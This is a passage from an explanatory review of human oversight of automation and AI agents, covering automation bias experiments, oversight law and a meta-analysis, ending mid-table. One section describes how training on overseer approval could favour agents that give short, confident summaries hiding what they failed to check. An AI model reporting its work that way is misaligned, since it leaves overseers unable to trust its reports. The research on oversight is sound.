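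In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic version of this argument, mainly about industrial plants. Designers who see operators as unreliable try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with the remaining tasks, which include handling abnormal conditions that nobody could plan for.

These operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

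Knowledge fades in the same way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The engineer on call may suspect an expired certificate because she once spent a night finding one. A colleague who joined after the shop installed the operations agent may have approved 200 rollbacks without ever diagnosing a failure.

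Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. The engineer, by contrast, gets a message on her phone while one payment in five is failing.

Bainbridge's best-known point is that a company automates a task because a computer does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the computer. If the computer considers more factors, faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. That judgement is a poor test if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task.

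That is too strong for many decisions about AI agents. An agent might search for an hour to find the expired certificate, but the engineer could confirm the date in seconds. The argument has more force when checking takes as much expertise as deciding, for example when the agent proposes to rewrite part of release 48. Another of Bainbridge's points applies poorly to AI agents. She cites research showing that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An engineer with 50 agents has the opposite problem, a constant stream of requests.

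Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt both recommendations and better displays. She writes that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. Operators may also learn little about how a plant works from a display that shows its state at a glance, if people remember information better when they have to work out its meaning. A picture of payments flowing to five banks would then help the engineer find the blocked branch today but leave her less able to diagnose a fault that the picture does not show. Bainbridge offered this concern about displays as speculation, and the mixed results on the generation effect are a reason to keep treating it that way.

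Her remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in normal work.

### A false sense of security

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that weak oversight can be worse than none. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people cannot provide the oversight required and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Agencies adopt systems they might otherwise reject, and agencies and their vendors can escape accountability for the harm these systems cause.

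A formal right to override an algorithm may mean little in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

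An approval step could increase the number of errors if it leads people to accept a less accurate agent. Suppose the shop would let an agent carry out rollbacks alone only if 97 in 100 were correct, but accepts 94 in 100 when an engineer has to approve each one. If she catches a third of the six errors, roughly the rate in Skitka's flight experiment, four get through, compared with three from the more accurate agent working without an overseer.

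More generally, if the shop would tolerate *a* errors from an agent acting alone and accepts *b* errors from a supervised one, supervision reduces the harm only when

detection rate > 1 − *a*/*b*

Here the engineer would have to catch more than half of the agent's errors. This result depends on the shop lowering its standard because a person signs off, which is the hardest part of Green's argument to test. A shop that would have installed the 94% agent without an engineer is better off with one.

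Green wants to shift responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency could still use human oversight, but it would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. A private business has no such public process, but its managers could still ask for the same evidence before relying on an approve button.

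### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

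One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to take over. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

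American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand. US rules nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Elish objects that automation has spread control across many people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

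This can happen even when the operator is partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he had not ruled out charges against the driver.

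If the shop's agent recommends a wrong rollback, the incident report may well name the engineer who approved it. Showing her evidence and letting her choose might make this worse, because the decision would look more like her own even if the agent never collected the data that would have changed her mind.

Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed, that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases show that organisations and the press can blame an overseer unfairly, but not how often overseers prevent accidents, because disasters that pilots avert are not among them.

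### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the underlying task, so these people lose skill, or never acquire it, and lose track of what the agent is doing. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. As a result, the overseer is least prepared for the rare failures where the agent most needs correcting.

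They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train language models partly on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve their work. A tired engineer is more likely to approve a short, confident summary than a long one that lists what the agent could not check. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training may favour agents that write more short, confident summaries, which make the next engineer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval doesn't depend on careful checking.

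The argument is plausible, but the paper is a position paper with no experiment, and much of the evidence it cites comes from related activities. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and other evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own inattention. Letting a model write an essay is a different task from checking an agent's rollback, and examining each rollback properly might even improve the overseer's diagnostic skill. To show that overseeing itself causes the decline, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of doing less of the original work.

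Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They partly agree that better tools would help, but no interface can give a tired engineer a rest or the knowledge she lacks. Their proposals therefore cover the workplace as well as the screen, in six groups:

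| Group | What it could mean at the online shop |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The engineer records her own view of the failure before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent handles routine restarts alone, and related actions arrive as one batch for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The shop plants known errors in the agent's proposals and counts how many she catches |
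| Training and exercises | She regularly diagnoses failures without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and hands long incidents to a colleague |
| Role design | The person who approves a rollback does not gain from approving it, and nobody sets her a target for speed |

Several of these measures would work even after the engineer's judgement had declined, because they don't depend on her noticing the decline. But behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to rate staff. If the shop judged her by how often she rejected proposals, she could raise her rate by rejecting a few good ones.

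### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, addresses automation bias directly. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of over-reliance, "as appropriate and proportionate". This applies in particular to systems that supply "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so it covers a diagnosis as well as a proposed action. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation.

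These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An agent that repairs a shop's payment software would probably fall outside both groups.

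Making overseers aware of automation bias protects only weakly against it. Skitka's experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail, and the students still followed about two thirds of its wrong directions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer has to clear in an hour. The analysis also raises doubts about how well courts and regulators could enforce a duty concerning a person's awareness.

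The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person caught a third of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of them, or about 56%. The gain would be smaller if a display showing high confidence led both people to accept the same false matches.

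The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. In the payment example, they would mean the following:

- The engineer has a working means of stopping the rollback or overriding the agent.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate the proposal.
- She has real authority to reject it, without fear of punishment for doing so.
- She has "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, including the risk to customers.

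The information on the screen mainly affects the second condition. The Polish advisers often lacked the third. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked the fourth. It sent welfare recipients debt notices after comparing two sets of income data. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without proper review.

The EDPS also cites a study by the European Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. One AI system aimed to reduce discrimination and another did not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests first. This supports the sceptics' point that an overseer may fully understand a recommendation and still approve something that harms other people.

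### What a weak check is worth

Defenders of human approval can concede much of this and still want to keep the approve button, because a check that misses most errors can easily be worth having when errors are expensive and reviews are short. Suppose the agent that gets 94 of 100 rollbacks right costs the shop $20,000 with each wrong one. An engineer who catches only two of the six errors saves $40,000. If she also holds up five correct rollbacks, at $2,000 each, the shop is still $30,000 ahead. At two minutes each, the 100 reviews take her three hours and 20 minutes.

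People also adapt to circumstances the designer did not foresee. *Ironies of Automation* remarks that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset, which designers too often treat as a liability. The engineer's memory of an old certificate failure is one such asset, as long as she retains it.

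The shop can also measure how well the check works by planting errors and counting how many she catches. The harness can block a planted rollback from running if she approves it. If she catches 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of about 20 percentage points either way, so the shop would need more tests before drawing firm conclusions. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Announcing the tests in advance and revealing each one afterwards might limit this loss of trust.

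An experiment would settle part of the dispute. The shop could randomly assign comparable proposals to an agent acting alone, an agent with an automatic check, or an agent with both the check and an engineer, then count the errors that got through, the good actions that were delayed and the hours of work. If adding the engineer barely improved the results, the sceptics would be right about that task. Fieldwork and usage data on people who oversee agents, and tests of redesigned interfaces, can supply some of these figures.

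Testing whether overseers get worse over time would take longer. Researchers could follow new overseers for a year and have half of them, chosen at random, regularly solve incidents without the agent. If both groups caught as many planted errors at the end of the year as at the start, the claim that overseeing erodes people's skills would look weak for that kind of work. If only the practising group kept its detection rate, that would show that overseeing does erode skills and that regular practice prevents it. If the rate fell in both groups, that would support the view that human approval is a weak safeguard whatever overseers are shown.

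Testing Green's claim requires evidence about organisations, such as whether agencies that rely on human sign-off adopt less accurate systems than comparable agencies that have to justify a system without it. Elish's complaint could still hold even with good results on all these tests, because an engineer who catches nine errors in ten can still take the blame for the tenth.

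## Whether wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong diagnoses

An overseer has more work to do when an agent gives only a diagnosis than when it also recommends an action. Designers who accept the extra work usually do so for safety, because they expect an engineer who reads "Release 48 is causing the payment errors" to catch a mistake more often than one who reads "Roll back to release 47". To test this, researchers can give some people a machine's diagnosis, give others the same diagnosis with a recommended action, and deliberately introduce errors into the machine's output. People who work without an aid show how well the others would have done alone. Few experiments follow this design, and their results conflict.

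### Pilots in icing conditions

Sarter and Schroeder published the best-known of these experiments in 2001. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and pilots have to respond differently to each. In a flight simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed what to do. The displays were sometimes wrong. The experimenters also varied when the ice appeared, whether the autopilot was on and whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing.

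Pilots handled the ice better with either display than with none when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. The drop was larger with the command display. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute the drop mainly to pilots who followed the display even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong.

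The command display included the diagnosis, so the extra damage presumably came from the recommendation. Each group had only nine pilots, so two or three unusually trusting ones could shift its result. But each group flew 180 approaches, and the participants were commercial pilots doing something close to their own job. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

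Wrong advice also did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar. Pilots can check a command against the usual response to tailplane ice if they know it, but those who have never encountered such ice have little to check it against. The same could happen to the engineer on call. She has done many rollbacks and may sense when one is out of place, but she will find it harder to judge a recommended repair that she has never carried out.

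### One wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey and his co-authors, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, got a different result. They had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm lit up, and the student had to find the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

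Fourteen students worked without an aid. Another 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, 14 had one that also listed recommended actions, and 14 had one that also carried out the actions once the student confirmed its plan. All the students had trained in a 4.5-hour session and passed a test. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

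The main session had five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults. Students with an aid used it in the second, third and fourth blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then, at the end of the fourth block, gave a wrong diagnosis of an extra fault. Until then it had worked very well, with correct diagnoses in about 100% of cases against 91% for the students without an aid. The groups with an aid compared as follows:

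| What the aid supplied | Average time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and automatic execution | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the extra fault correctly. A wrong diagnosis by itself therefore misled many students who would probably have been right without it. Adding a wrong recommendation misled one more student, and the differences among the groups with an aid were not statistically significant.

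This does not establish that the two kinds of advice are equally dangerous. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and one student makes up seven percentage points of a group. The diagnosis and recommendation groups differed by seven points, with a margin of error of about 37 points either way. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that wrong recommendations are much more harmful than wrong diagnoses, or somewhat less harmful.

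The recommended actions also brought little benefit. Students who received them identified faults no faster than students with only a diagnosis and kept the oxygen in range about as well. Performance clearly improved only when the aid carried out the work itself.

The reason may be that a diagnosis in this task nearly determines what to do. Once a student believes that a particular valve is leaking, only one item on the repair menu matches. Similarly, an engineer who is told "Release 48 is causing the payment errors" has little left to decide, while one who is told "Every failing payment goes through the same bank" still has several possible causes to test and several actions to choose from. If this explanation is right, leaving out the recommendation protects the engineer only when the diagnosis leaves a real choice open. The icing experiment fits this explanation poorly. The recommendation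 made things worse there, even though telling a pilot where the ice is must narrow the choice of response almost as much as telling a student which valve is leaking.

Other features of a task can matter far more than whether the aid stops at a diagnosis or goes further. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments, also with a simulated life-support system, in which the aid gave a diagnosis and suggested what to do about it. In one of them 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another 75% did. Both experiments used the same kind of aid, yet the difference between them is nearly four times the largest difference between the three kinds of aid in the table.

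### Choosing targets under time pressure

The results of a third comparison match those of the icing experiment. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested people on military command decisions, with one aid that organised information and three that supported the decision to different extents. All four aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, people decided less accurately than they did unaided. According to Manzey's summary, accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best.

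This result bears on how to present a recommendation as well as whether to give one. Three of Rovira's aids supported the decision, so all three would usually be classified as going beyond diagnosis, but they did not all cause the same amount of harm when wrong. An agent that shows the engineer a ranked list, as in Opp's design, may mislead her less than one that shows only "Roll back to release 47".

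Later work on a similar task gives some idea of the size of the loss. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues showed 100 adults a map with three enemy units, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit to engage it. The aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click to see the distances it was based on.

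| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No aid | 83.2% |
| Aid always right | 93.8% |
| Aid right 80% of the time | 88.8% |

If participants handled correct advice equally well whether or not the aid sometimes erred, they decided correctly on about 69% of the trials with wrong advice, about 15 points below their unaided score. This loss is smaller than in the capsule, perhaps because anyone could check a pairing by looking at the map.

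Even with one recommendation in five wrong, people did better overall than they had alone. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone did the unaided trials first. Parasuraman and colleagues also selected the participants for variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry, so they were not a random sample. The experiment measures the harm from wrong recommendations, but it cannot show whether wrong diagnoses would have done less harm, because nobody received information without a recommendation.

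### Losing the aid and being misled by it

An aid can also fail by becoming unavailable. If the operations agent goes offline during an outage, the engineer has to find the cause and fix it herself, and she may be out of practice after months of approving the agent's proposals. This is a different problem from failing to notice when the agent wrongly attributes an outage to release 48. An engineer in good practice might handle the outage well on her own, yet still approve the wrong rollback because she was busy.

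Researchers often describe both as performance "when automation fails", so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Someone deciding whether to show diagnoses or recommendations needs to know about both, but only tests with wrong advice show which kind of advice misleads people more.

In the fifth block of the capsule experiment, the students who had been using an aid worked by hand, as they had in the first block. They diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster, probably because they had had more practice. The groups whose aid had given a diagnosis or recommended actions also became better at keeping the oxygen in range, but the group whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse.

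Manzey and his co-authors found this last effect by combining the diagnosis and recommendation groups and comparing them with the execution group. It suggests that people who never perform an action do not get better at it, but it is no reason to prefer a diagnosis to a recommendation. The students had also used their aid for only two hours, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer who has relied on an agent for a year.

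Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a similar pattern with a planning task. People took longer to decide after they lost a decision aid, and the delay was greatest with an expert system much like the aid that carried out its own plan once the user agreed. Here too the harm came with a high degree of automation, but the experiment is better evidence about losing an aid than about receiving wrong advice from it.

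One experiment suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the life-support simulation to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. People who had worked with the veto coped better when the aid broke down completely, and they had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the aid gave them a fixed period to object, and the other group may not have felt it had that time to check. A veto notice with a five-minute countdown might similarly prompt the engineer to look at the logs, provided she is at her desk.

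Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people operate a simulated robotic arm. Some of the automation recommended camera views and some controlled the arm's path. As the automation took over later stages of the work, performance improved and workload fell, but people did much worse when it failed. Li and colleagues therefore recommended a medium stage of automation. However, the failures were in the system that controlled the arm's path and in another meant to keep it away from hazards. The results show the danger of relying on a machine to act, but not whether the operators would have caught a bad recommendation less often than a bad diagnosis.

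### A pooled analysis and its most striking number

In 2014 two of the Berlin researchers and two colleagues in the United States published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one with the space capsule. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes in a form that the researchers could combine, so they instead ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. They gave two conditions the same performance rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

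They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of conditions, one asks whether the more automated condition also had the better performance. With *C* pairs that agree and *D* pairs that disagree,

τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

A value of +1 means that performance rose at every step up in automation, −1 that it fell at every step, and 0 that there was no consistent direction. The researchers averaged the values across experiments, and then did so again for six experiments in which the automation crossed from analysing information to helping choose or carry out an action:

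| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments that cross from diagnosis to action support |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with the aid working | +.51 (16 experiments) | +.68 |
| By hand, after the aid breaks down | −.34 (9 experiments) | −.90 |

The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. They conclude that the risk rises most when a machine moves from assessing the situation to selecting actions. They base their explanation on Slamecka and Graf's generation effect.

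The correlation of −.90 is weaker evidence for withholding recommendations than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the aid broke down. The values were −.82 in the capsule experiment and −1 in another experiment from the Berlin laboratory, published in 2011. Their average is −.91, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The other four, which include the icing experiment, Rovira's study of command decisions and Crocoll and Coury's 1990 comparison of status with recommendation, did not measure performance after a failure. The same two experiments also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average of the remaining seven is about −.17, compared with −.34 for all nine.

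Nor does the capsule experiment's value reflect a difference between diagnosis and recommendation. Its three aids form three pairs. The diagnosis and recommendation groups tie, because both improved in controlling the system by hand. The execution group did worse than each of them, which makes two pairs that disagree. The formula gives

τ = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −.82

which is exactly the value in the meta-analysis. All of the decline comes from automatic execution. The 2011 experiment's value of −1 shows that performance fell with every increase in automation the researchers compared, but the number alone cannot show how much of the fall came from adding a recommendation. With only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1, however small it is.

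The −.90 also reflects the loss of the aid, because performance after failure in the meta-analysis means doing the task by hand when the automation has broken down completely. The meta-analysis counted errors from following wrong advice under situation awareness, along with questionnaires and other measures of how well people understood what was going on. Across 11 experiments, situation awareness fell as automation increased, with a modest correlation of −.29 that was only just statistically significant. The icing experiment found that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong diagnoses, which is more relevant to the choice between them than anything else in the collection. But the experiment enters the analysis only under routine performance, so neither the −.90 nor the −.29 reflects that finding.

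The researchers also found the boundary between diagnosis and action while looking for factors that might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments than in others. A boundary found this way is worth testing in a new experiment, but it is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. The researchers acknowledged that they had few studies and that ranks are coarse, treating a large loss and a small one alike. Ranking can also hide real effects, because an experiment with too few participants to detect a difference counts as a tie.

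The evidence for the broader trade-off is stronger. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation in most of the 16 experiments. Nine of them had data on breakdowns, and in five of those, people with more automation did worse once they had to work by hand. The meta-analysis found no middle degree of automation that gave people the benefits without any drawbacks. This is a good reason for the shop to make sure that its engineers can manage without the agent, but it is weak evidence that they will catch a wrong diagnosis much more often than a wrong recommendation.

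### Whether the trade-off holds in skilled work

In most of the 18 experiments the participants were students doing a task they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results apply to people with years of training in complicated jobs. They picked out the four experiments that did not use students, and added one of their own with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, which they had not yet published:

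| Participants | Correlation of automation with routine performance | Correlation with performance after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −.82 | Not measured |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | Not measured |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial pilots (the icing experiment) | +1 | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | Not measured |

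The average for routine performance is close to zero, far from the +.51 in the meta-analysis. The nuclear operators had better situation awareness with more automation. This effect was large, and it was the opposite of the usual prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that ranking systems by degree of automation may give useful predictions for simple work, but they object that the meta-analysis includes no warning against applying its results to complex work, where there is so little evidence.

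This is a serious objection to the claim that more automation reliably improves routine performance. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people do badly when automation fails, because the only result on that point came from the controllers. A zero can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference, and experiments with licensed operators tend to be small because they are hard to recruit. The meta-analysis compared experts with novices and found no difference, but with only three experiments on experts it was unlikely to find one.

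Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in response to David Kaber, who agrees that individual experiments conflict and that too many use artificial tasks. He still defends the models because they are handy and designers have nothing better, and he wants more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not handy for designing a safety-critical system. They also doubt that more detail would help, since they suspect the concepts themselves are wrong.

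As evidence, they cite people who have tried to use the rankings. Several airlines first had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the many possible combinations do not form a single scale. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

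An AI agent is also likely to be hard to rank by degree of automation. In a single incident the operations agent might show a log without comment, diagnose one problem, recommend a fix for another and restart a server on its own. The engineer would learn little about where she needs to be careful from a single rating of the whole agent. Researchers can still compare a diagnosis with a recommendation for the same decision, as Sarter and Schroeder did with the icing displays.

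That experiment complicates the objection about skilled work, because its participants were professionals in a realistic simulator, and wrong recommendations hurt their performance more than wrong diagnoses did. It is the only known experiment with experts to compare the two directly. Jamieson and Skraaning list it with a +1 for routine performance, but their table uses the same columns as the meta-analysis, so it also leaves out what happened when the displays were wrong. A similar experiment with engineers and real incident records would be a better guide to overseeing an operations agent than any of the pooled correlations.

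## Why people accept wrong machine advice

An engineer who approves a wrong rollback may never have opened the logs, or she may have seen in them that every failing payment went through one bank and decided that the agent probably knew better. The incident report could look the same in both cases, but the shop would need different remedies. Putting a breakdown by bank next to the approve button should help an engineer who doesn't check the logs, but it may do little for one who checks them and sides with the agent anyway. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason for the behaviour.

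### Failing to look

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in 1996. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) offered two explanations for commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine. People may not look for information that would confirm or contradict the advice, or they may find such information and discount it because it conflicts with what the computer recommended.

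Their experiment appears to be the flight simulation in Skitka's NASA report, in which students with an automated aid followed about two thirds of its wrong directions. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six wrong directions and only one followed none.

On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's directions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong directions followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −.44). The strongest correlation (.66) was between following wrong directions and agreeing that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. The students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that led them to do it.

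Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that gave people the readings, so they didn't have to look for them. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices with different stated reliabilities, such as a computer that was right 50% of the time and gauges that were right 80%. If people discount evidence that contradicts a computer, they should favour the computer even when both sources are equally reliable.

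On average, the students favored neither the computer nor the gauges. Skitka scored each choice for the computer as +1 and each choice for the gauges as −1, and the mean was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, gave means of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong directions mainly because they had not checked the instruments.

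The scenarios support that conclusion only in part. The mean can be zero when people lean in opposite directions, and in the aircraft scenario the scores formed two clusters. One group chose the computer about 12 times in 18 and the other chose the gauges about as often, so some students may well discount evidence against a machine. People who oversee agents also don't see "correct 80% of the time" printed beside each source, so an engineer has to judge for herself how far to trust the logs and the agent.

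Students in the reactor scenario also tended to prefer action. One source indicated that the reactor was overheating and needed an emergency shutdown, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students followed the shutdown warning in about 68% of choices when it came from the computer and 69% when it came from the gauges. In the car scenario, they also tended to stop the car on either source's warning, at least in a safe neighbourhood. The aid in the simulator usually recommended an action while the gauges implied that students should do nothing or something else, so some of the errors there may reflect a preference for action more than trust in a computer. An engineer facing a stream of failed payments may approve a rollback partly because it feels better than waiting.

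Neither a second person nor a reminder to check reduced errors in an experiment by Skitka's group, though both should help if people simply fail to look. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The second student in each pair helped to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Only training about the two kinds of error helped, and only with commission errors. Doubling the number of overseers may therefore add much less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. Both members of each pair had other work to do and the same aid to rely on.

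### Looking without seeing

Written scenarios show what people choose when the evidence is in front of them. To find out whether people look for evidence during a task, researchers have to record what they open. The simulated life-support system that Manzey's group used to compare kinds of aid allows this because each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. Verifying a diagnosis usually takes two to four readings.

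In two earlier studies of this kind of system by Bahner and colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most of the people who erred had not checked the diagnosis properly, though a minority had opened all the information they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, checked less. These results fit Skitka's conclusion that people follow wrong advice because they fail to check it.

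In Manzey's first experiment, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to check the aid's diagnoses while it was working well. They gradually stopped opening relevant but unnecessary readings, which saved effort without making their checks less conclusive. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

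Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The first group may have slowed down because they noticed the contradiction, so their pace cannot explain why some students noticed it and others did not. But if the 11 who missed the error had seen the contradiction and weighed it against the aid's diagnosis, they would probably have slowed down too. Manzey and his co-authors suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

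A second experiment tested this with 88 engineering students. All of them used the aid that diagnoses a fault, plans the repair and carries it out once the student agrees. The aid diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. For half the students, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected five blocks of work, so they could not guess when the session would end.

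As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings he or she had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Comparing these answers with the computer's log separated three routes to the same error:

| What the student did before following the wrong diagnosis | Students |
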